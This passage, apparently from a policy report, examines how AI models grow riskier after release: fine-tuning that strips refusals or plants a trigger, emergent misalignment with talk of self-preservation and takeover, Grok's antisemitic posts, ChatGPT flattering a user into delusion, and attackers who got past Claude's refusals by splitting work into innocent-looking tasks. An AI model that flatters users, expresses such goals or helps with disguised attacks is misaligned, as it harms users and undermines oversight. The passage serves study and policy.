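| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ slightly because the team used different system prompts with different datasets.

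Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for honest customers, because these are standard datasets of everyday requests and helpful answers. A company could use them to make a model more useful and unintentionally weaken its refusals. It wouldn't notice unless it tested for that. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse.

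Developers can screen customers' fine-tuning data, but the screening OpenAI already had in place stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. Another ten examples contained nothing toxic and passed every filter the team tried, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%.

Later research suggests that even perfect screening for harmful content would not be enough. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

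The developer can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. The fine-tuned models remained much less safe than the original.

The remaining option is to test each private copy before the customer can use it, which should catch most accidental damage. This is less reliable against someone who expects the test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the instructions in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when the prompt included a secret trigger.

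Both models are long obsolete, and the researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, so these rates don't apply to models sold today. The basic finding has held up better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 result that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.5% in models of the standard design.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

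The models in those experiments became more willing to carry out harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, in work that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people, a desire to preserve itself or a plan to take over the world, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the effect.

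How often the behaviour occurred depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein put the rate at 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, though it is still very high for answers like these.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences that did not suggest a harmful ending, had each model complete every sentence three times, and used another model to score the results. For a sentence about what the speaker would do after being betrayed, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy fine-tuned on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun. The researchers counted a model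 as affected only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but most of the open-weight models did not. The pair trained each model twice, with different random settings, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became misaligned both times. Three others did so once. The effect was generally stronger in larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5), which fits this pattern. If size is the reason, small models are a poor guide to how frontier models will respond to fine-tuning. But very few models this large have been tested this way, and DeepSeek's base model, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in only one of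 its two runs.

#### Possible explanations

One explanation is that the narrow training wears away the alignment a model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein favour this view, partly because other researchers have found evidence that a misaligned model's internal activity resembles that of the model before its safety training. They also found that the models best aligned at the start worsened the most. If that holds, a good score before release does not show that a model will withstand fine-tuning. They caution that these models may simply have been more sensitive to any fine-tuning, whether on secure or insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, based on the personas, or characters, that a model can adopt.

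Weaknesses of this sort may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use these recordings to predict, to some extent, how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. Developers might one day use such a method to find out before release where a model is likely to fail, but they would still have to guess what customers will train the model to do.

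#### Whether customers can avoid it

Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved snapshots during fine-tuning and found that the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still no worse aligned than its secure-code version. Across the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, stopping at the last safe snapshot kept 93% of what the model would have learned on average, and 75% in the worst case. They had no access to snapshots of GPT-4o, so they made each training step smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

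Zhang and colleagues were less successful. They tried several training schedules for one narrow task and found no run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can master a task while its fit to the training examples is still improving.

Even if stopping early works, someone has to test the snapshots for misbehaviour unrelated to the task to know when to stop. This testing would take place long after the original developer's own tests, and a hospital that trains Larch on discharge letters has little reason to do it.

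### Simulating an attacker before release

A developer can respond by fine-tuning the model itself before release and judging it by the result. The best example is OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned version mostly scored below o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, Wallace and colleagues report that it did about as well as o3 on average and, with web browsing, scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data for that skill.

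In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, and its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, none of the models succeeded without hints. They mismanaged their time, misused their tools and abandoned promising approaches, which are general faults that are hard to fix by training on hacking exercises. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused the exercises.

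OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. The test was demanding because few outsiders have training methods as good as OpenAI's. It counters the complaint that testing before release can only assess the model as released.

OpenAI's fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss can't show what attackers could do with better methods and data. Wallace and colleagues admit that their datasets were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not put back the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. The effects of filtering can survive moderate fine-tuning, but an attacker with the missing documents and enough computing power might go further than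 OpenAI did. Anyone who attacks gpt-oss in 2027 will have the same weights that OpenAI released in August 2025 and two more years of published research to draw on.

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass this test and together raise capabilities to a dangerous level.

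The study also covered only dangerous abilities in two fields. It did not test whether an ordinary customer's fine-tuning might make gpt-oss deceptive or hostile. Schreiber and Goldstein later included gpt-oss in their insecure-code experiment, and it was not among the models that became misaligned. This result is reassuring, but OpenAI did not have it when it published the weights.

### Who becomes responsible for a changed model

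Under the EU's AI Act, a company that updates its own model keeps its duties as the model's "provider". The European Commission (2025) considers someone else who modifies the model to be the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses one third as much computation as training the original model did.

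Suppose that Larch took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The line is then

6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25 operations.

A customer who fine-tunes Larch with 10^21 operations is below it by a factor of

2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^21 = 20,000.

The customer does not become a provider, and even 10^21 operations is a lot for fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples of code, or 2.7 million tokens if each example was 500 tokens long. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 200 billion parameters, an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size, would take about 3 × 10^18 operations. Fine-tuning on that scale can produce emergent misalignment, and it uses less than one six-millionth of the computation at Larch's threshold.

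If a modifier doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the line for a model with systemic risk is one third of the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For Larch, this is one sixth of the true line. A customer who used 10^25 operations would become a provider if Larch's developer kept the figure secret, but not if the developer published it.

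A modifier who exceeds the threshold must complete the paperwork on training data and copyright, but only for the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models. The Commission explains that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change the risk. The experiments above suggest that the effects of much smaller modifications can also be hard to foresee.

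The Commission argues that a fixed computation threshold would treat customers differently depending on the size of the model they chose, because the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a larger model. It also acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says that it may change its approach. But modifications that use very little computation can change a model's safety a great deal.

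It isn't entirely clear whether a dangerous modification that uses little compute could make someone a provider. The guidelines call the one-third test "indicative", and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads them as requiring a case-by-case judgement of whether a change is significant. On that reading, someone who stripped out Larch's safeguards with 10^21 operations might become a provider because the systemic risk had changed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests otherwise, since it says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it identifies as cases above one third.

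The one-third test is still in place. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they state that they will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

Below the line, the original developer remains responsible for the model and has to keep assessing Larch's systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. This works for fine-tuning through an interface, because the developer can inspect the data, test each copy and switch off the bad ones. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may also help to decide who has modified a model, so the developer might count as the modifier of its customers' private copies. With open weights, the developer keeps its duty but cannot control what downloaders do with the model, and a downloader whose retraining stays below the line has no duties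 as a model provider.

American proposals set the threshold differently. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a fine-tuning minimum of 3 × 10^25 operations, which for Larch is close to the European figure. Section 121 of the June draft has no minimum, but it only determines which state laws apply. Under a training-stage rule with no provision for modified models, the developer's duties would end before the first customer uploaded any data, so even the arrangement for closed models would disappear.

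## Capability gained after training without changing the weights

Larch could also become more capable in June with the same weights the company tested in March. Users might write better instructions for it, connect it to new tools, let it reason for longer or run many copies of it together.

### How a fixed model can do more

The easiest method is to write a better prompt. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so asking it to work through a problem step by step makes it use more computation and gives it intermediate steps to build on. Including a few solved examples in the prompt can also help.

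Tools give a model abilities that its weights lack. A calculator lets it do exact arithmetic, and a browser lets it find facts more recent than its training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) mentions a riskier case, in which researchers connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals.

A scaffold controls what the model sees at each step and what happens to its output. It might split a job into parts, give each part to a separate copy of the model, store the copies' notes, and return error messages so the copies can try again. This creates a team of agents that can all have the same weights.

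Most of these methods use more inference compute, and so do repeated attempts. Suppose Larch succeeds at a hacking task 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

Making many attempts at a task only helps a user who can tell which one worked. That is easy for a computer break-in and much harder for a laboratory recipe that nobody has tried. A low score on a hacking test is therefore less reassuring if the testers allowed only one attempt per task.

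### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point improvement on a mathematics test and a five-point improvement on a programming test may represent very different advances. To compare methods, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the extra training that would have achieved the same thing, which they call the compute-equivalent gain:

1. Take a model trained with C operations and measure its score without the new method.
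2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the number of operations needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, which often gave them only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation.

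Toolformer required changing the model's weights, at about 0.1% of the original training cost. The methods in this table do not change the model's weights, although the verifier is a second model that needs its own training.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
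| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold with memory and sub-tasks | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one, because even a 200-fold increase in running cost is small for a single user compared with the cost of training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million.

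These figures are from 2023, and the same methods would probably add less today, because developers now train models to reason step by step and to use tools. The gain also depends heavily on the task. One fine-tuning method in the survey had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the computation.

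With that caution in mind, suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and a customer's scaffold has a gain of 5 on some dangerous task. On that task the model now performs like one trained with

5 × 3 × 10^25 = 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

That is above the 10^26 threshold in several laws, but the model did not cross it in training, and the scaffold added nothing to its training total. The scaffold also would not count under the EU's one-third test for modified models, which measures the computation used to modify the model. Larch itself, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would need a gain of only about 1.7 times to reach the equivalent of 10^26.

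### One model, two setups

The clearest recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number a human needs.

OpenAI was puzzled by how badly its models did on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Part of the cause was the harness, the testers' term for a scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when the record grew too long.

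OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found a similar effect in the later GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for its standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and for an adapted setup with OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

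| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost of the run | Adapted setup | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, the score more than tripled between low and maximum effort, though the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The whole run cost less at maximum effort, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. The effort setting is therefore an imperfect guide to the total computation used.

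The software setup affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapted setup and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard setup at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the weights were the same in both setups.

The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's new model scored 7.6 points higher than the old one on the standard setup, whereas changing the software around the old model, at the same maximum effort, had raised its score by 35.9 points.

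ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard setup, because a shared, minimal interface makes it fairer to compare models from different companies. A capability test for safety instead needs results from setups designed to improve the model's performance. The effect of such a setup on a dangerous task could be larger or smaller than its effect on puzzle games.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a sandbox where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, predicting the guards' patrols, and checking its predictions against what happened. A capable model can build part of its own scaffold, so testers who don't let it write code may miss abilities that an ordinary programming product would give it.

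### Laws that select models by training compute

A threshold on training compute has a practical advantage over any test because a company can estimate the number of operations before a training run starts, when there is no model to test. The number was also a reasonable guide to capability while developers made progress mainly by training bigger models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that trend, but OpenAI did not follow it.

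Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that these changes caused it.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that the models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier. A law that requires testing each model trained with more than 10^26 operations would not cover them,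 even if the company owed general duties because it had trained a larger model.

Kaplan was responding to a different proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies set themselves limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. A company would not cross each limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The figures reported by IT之家 for four OpenAI models show the problem:

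| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Some of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights and can be counted toward a compute threshold. But these models also reason at length before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from inference compute, which a training threshold leaves out.

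Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, with its risk of reward hacking. A threshold on total training compute could similarly give a company just below it a reason to seek further gains from scaffolds and inference.

#### Lowering the threshold

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He says relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That claim is hard to assess, because the models involved were OpenAI's and McCandlish says Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures.

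A lower threshold provides a safety margin. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers every model that would need less than a tenfold gain to match one trained with 10^26 operations, including the model in the example above.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he calls the threshold about 100 times too low because leading models take roughly 10^27 operations. Anthropic's disclosure, two days after that article, shows that 10^27 is a poor estimate for most Claude models. It may still fit some competitors' models, since McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than they do. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would address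 much of the objection about cost.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers can try to allow for later gains before release by testing a model with the strongest scaffold available and by adding a margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. A company that considered a certain level of hacking ability dangerous would then apply its protections at a lower level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also recommends margins, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

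The ARC-AGI-3 results support the case for testing with strong scaffolds. The settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already in use in OpenAI's products, so nobody had to predict them. Even under a training-stage rule, requiring testers to use at least the developer's own best software would have revealed that gain before release. Adding a margin to the weaker result might not have been enough. Doubling the 13.3% would have given an estimate of 26.6%, still well below the score the model reached with those settings.

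It is much harder to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet. Suppose a tester uses the best current software and adds a margin of 10, measured as compute-equivalent gain. Suppose too that new prompts, tools and scaffolds together improve a fixed model by a factor of 3 each year. The margin runs out after t years, where

3^t = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The factor of 3 is invented, and Davidson and colleagues did not estimate a yearly rate. But how long the margin lasts depends heavily on the speed of progress. If improvements arrive twice as fast, the yearly factor becomes 9 and the margin lasts just over a year. To last two years at that speed, the margin would have to be 81. That would lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 1.2 × 10^24 and strengthen Sacks's complaint about smaller developers.

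Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

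METR's estimate also describes a series of new models, and a fixed model may improve more slowly or even stop improving. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as models get more time to reason. If every kind of improvement levelled off like this, a large enough margin could last as long as people used the model.

Astra's results give reason to doubt that testers would recognise the limit when they reached it. On the standard setup, its score rose by 16 points between medium and high effort, then by 4.5 and 3.4 points with further increases in effort. A tester who saw only those results might have concluded that Astra could not get much beyond 63%, although the same weights could score nearly 100% with better software. On the adapted setup, Astra scored 99.9%, so the test could not measure any further gain. Davidson and colleagues considered it an open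 question how much improvement combining several methods could provide.

How long the margin has to last depends on how the company releases the model. If Larch runs on the company's own servers, the margin only has to hold until the company tests Larch again with the latest scaffolds. If the weights are open, the margin has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

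## Harms that depend on users, product settings and length of use

Larch can also do harm without gaining any new capability. Its output depends on its system prompt and on everything the user has typed so far, so the same weights can behave well in one product and badly in another. Each answer may look harmless by itself, and the user's purpose may become clear only when someone reads many answers together.

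### New instructions for Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users in public on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI edited Grok's published system prompt to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler".

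xAI blamed the software around the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. These led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

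Grok's behaviour changed within hours of the update and xAI reported no retraining, which supports this account. But Musk also pointed to other causes. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so users who wanted an outrageous reply could get one. Three days later, in a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained that he had spent hours adjusting the instructions but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," meaning the trained model under the product. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably played a part.

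These explanations are compatible. Instructions can only bring out behaviour that the weights allow, and a model trained on other data might have answered the same posts without copying them. Better training could therefore have made the outburst milder. But xAI could replace the instructions within days, and building a new foundation model takes far longer.

No test of Grok's weights in the spring would have revealed what a July update would do. Testing the update probably would have, since a fault that the public noticed in under a day can't have been very rare. xAI could have fed the updated bot a few hundred recent posts from X and read the replies. However, the old instructions had come back without the company's knowledge, so the test would have had to use exactly the same software as the live bot. Staff who tested only the instructions they thought they were using might have found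 nothing wrong. A rule that covers only training would not have required this test, because the model was already public and nobody was training it.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI did not explain the cause. One plausible reason is that a model responds to the whole conversation, so a long history can outweigh behavior it learned mostly from short examples.

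Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose Larch gives a user in distress an unsafe reply once in every 1,000 replies, and that each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1% in a conversation with 10 replies, and

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18% in a conversation with 200 replies.

If the failure rate also doubles halfway through the longer conversation, the chance rises to

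1 − (0.999^100 × 0.998^100) ≈ 26%.

A company that tested only first replies would measure a failure rate of 0.1% and have no sign of the rest.

A developer can test long conversations before release, but only if someone thinks to write the test. By October 2025, OpenAI had built a set of long conversations from real situations, choosing those most likely to make a model fail. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. After retraining ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI compared it with the mid-August version of GPT-5 on other sets of difficult conversations. The table gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards.

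| Subject of the conversations | GPT-5 in August | GPT-5 after the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These gains probably overstate the improvement, because OpenAI used the same written definitions of good and bad replies to train the model and to grade it. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, though they agreed on which replies were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Both OpenAI's grading and the clinicians' comparison still suggest that training can fix much of this problem.

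The low August scores belong to a model that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that when GPT-5 launched, the company was still trying to establish better tests for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before each release. The delay is more serious because of the number of people affected. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though it warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. At 500 million weekly users, the figure it gave in spring 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week.

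OpenAI could act without waiting to retrain its models. In early September, it announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By the end of the month, it was testing the switch between models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary. Two models can therefore contribute to one conversation, and testing each separately would not show how well they work together.

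#### Risk spread over several conversations

A person may mention violent thoughts on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question in a new chat on Thursday. Thursday's message alone gives ChatGPT no reason for caution. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a serious concern arises.

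In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the wider set of updates improved safe responses by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% gain could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may be wrong about a user's state of mind.

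The summaries are a product feature, so a company could switch them off without changing the model's weights. Results obtained with them on would then no longer apply to what users get.

#### The states' lawsuits

Nine American states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida filed first, on June 1, 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on October 14. These eight states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages users to harm themselves or others. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has found these allegations to be true.

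Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns features that a test of the model's weights wouldn't assess. It objects to ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default and lets the chatbot refer to past conversations. Florida alleges that this feature draws people into ever longer use by reinforcing whatever they have told the chatbot, and that the free version does not check users' ages at all. A reply that suits an adult may be wrong for a 12-year-old, and the company can't determine a user's age from the weights alone.

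Florida's main example of harm from prolonged use is Allan Brooks, who spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, the chatbot persuaded Brooks that he had made a discovery that broke modern encryption and, when he asked, assured him that it was not role-playing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Those figures are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of how many other people would have come to believe the same thing or how Brooks would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot.

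The broader claim that heavy use damages people socially is harder to prove. Florida cites a four-week study in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, but lonely people may simply use it more. A later experiment avoided that problem by paying randomly chosen users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Their loneliness fell slightly and their general well-being did not change, according to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*. Most of the 625 participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the result is weak evidence about people who treat it as a companion.

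In response to Florida's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts a user's age and a more protective setting for anyone whose age is uncertain (Sky News, *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, 2026). Mint reported that after the October suits, a spokesperson told reporters that no system is perfect and that the company would keep improving its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages.

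PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. If he is right, better tests would not have been enough, because OpenAI also needed to act on the warnings it already had. OpenAI did overrule its expert testers before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though their doubts about that model were vague.

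The eight states ask courts both to change how ChatGPT operates, particularly with young users, and to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. Their suits rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law. Both federal texts preserve generally applicable laws like these, so such suits could probably continue even if Congress limited the states' power over model development.

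### Harmless-looking requests with one purpose

Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 while monitoring how people used its models. The company has high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

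Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the group divided the work into small tasks that looked innocent and posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Honest security staff routinely make many of the same requests.

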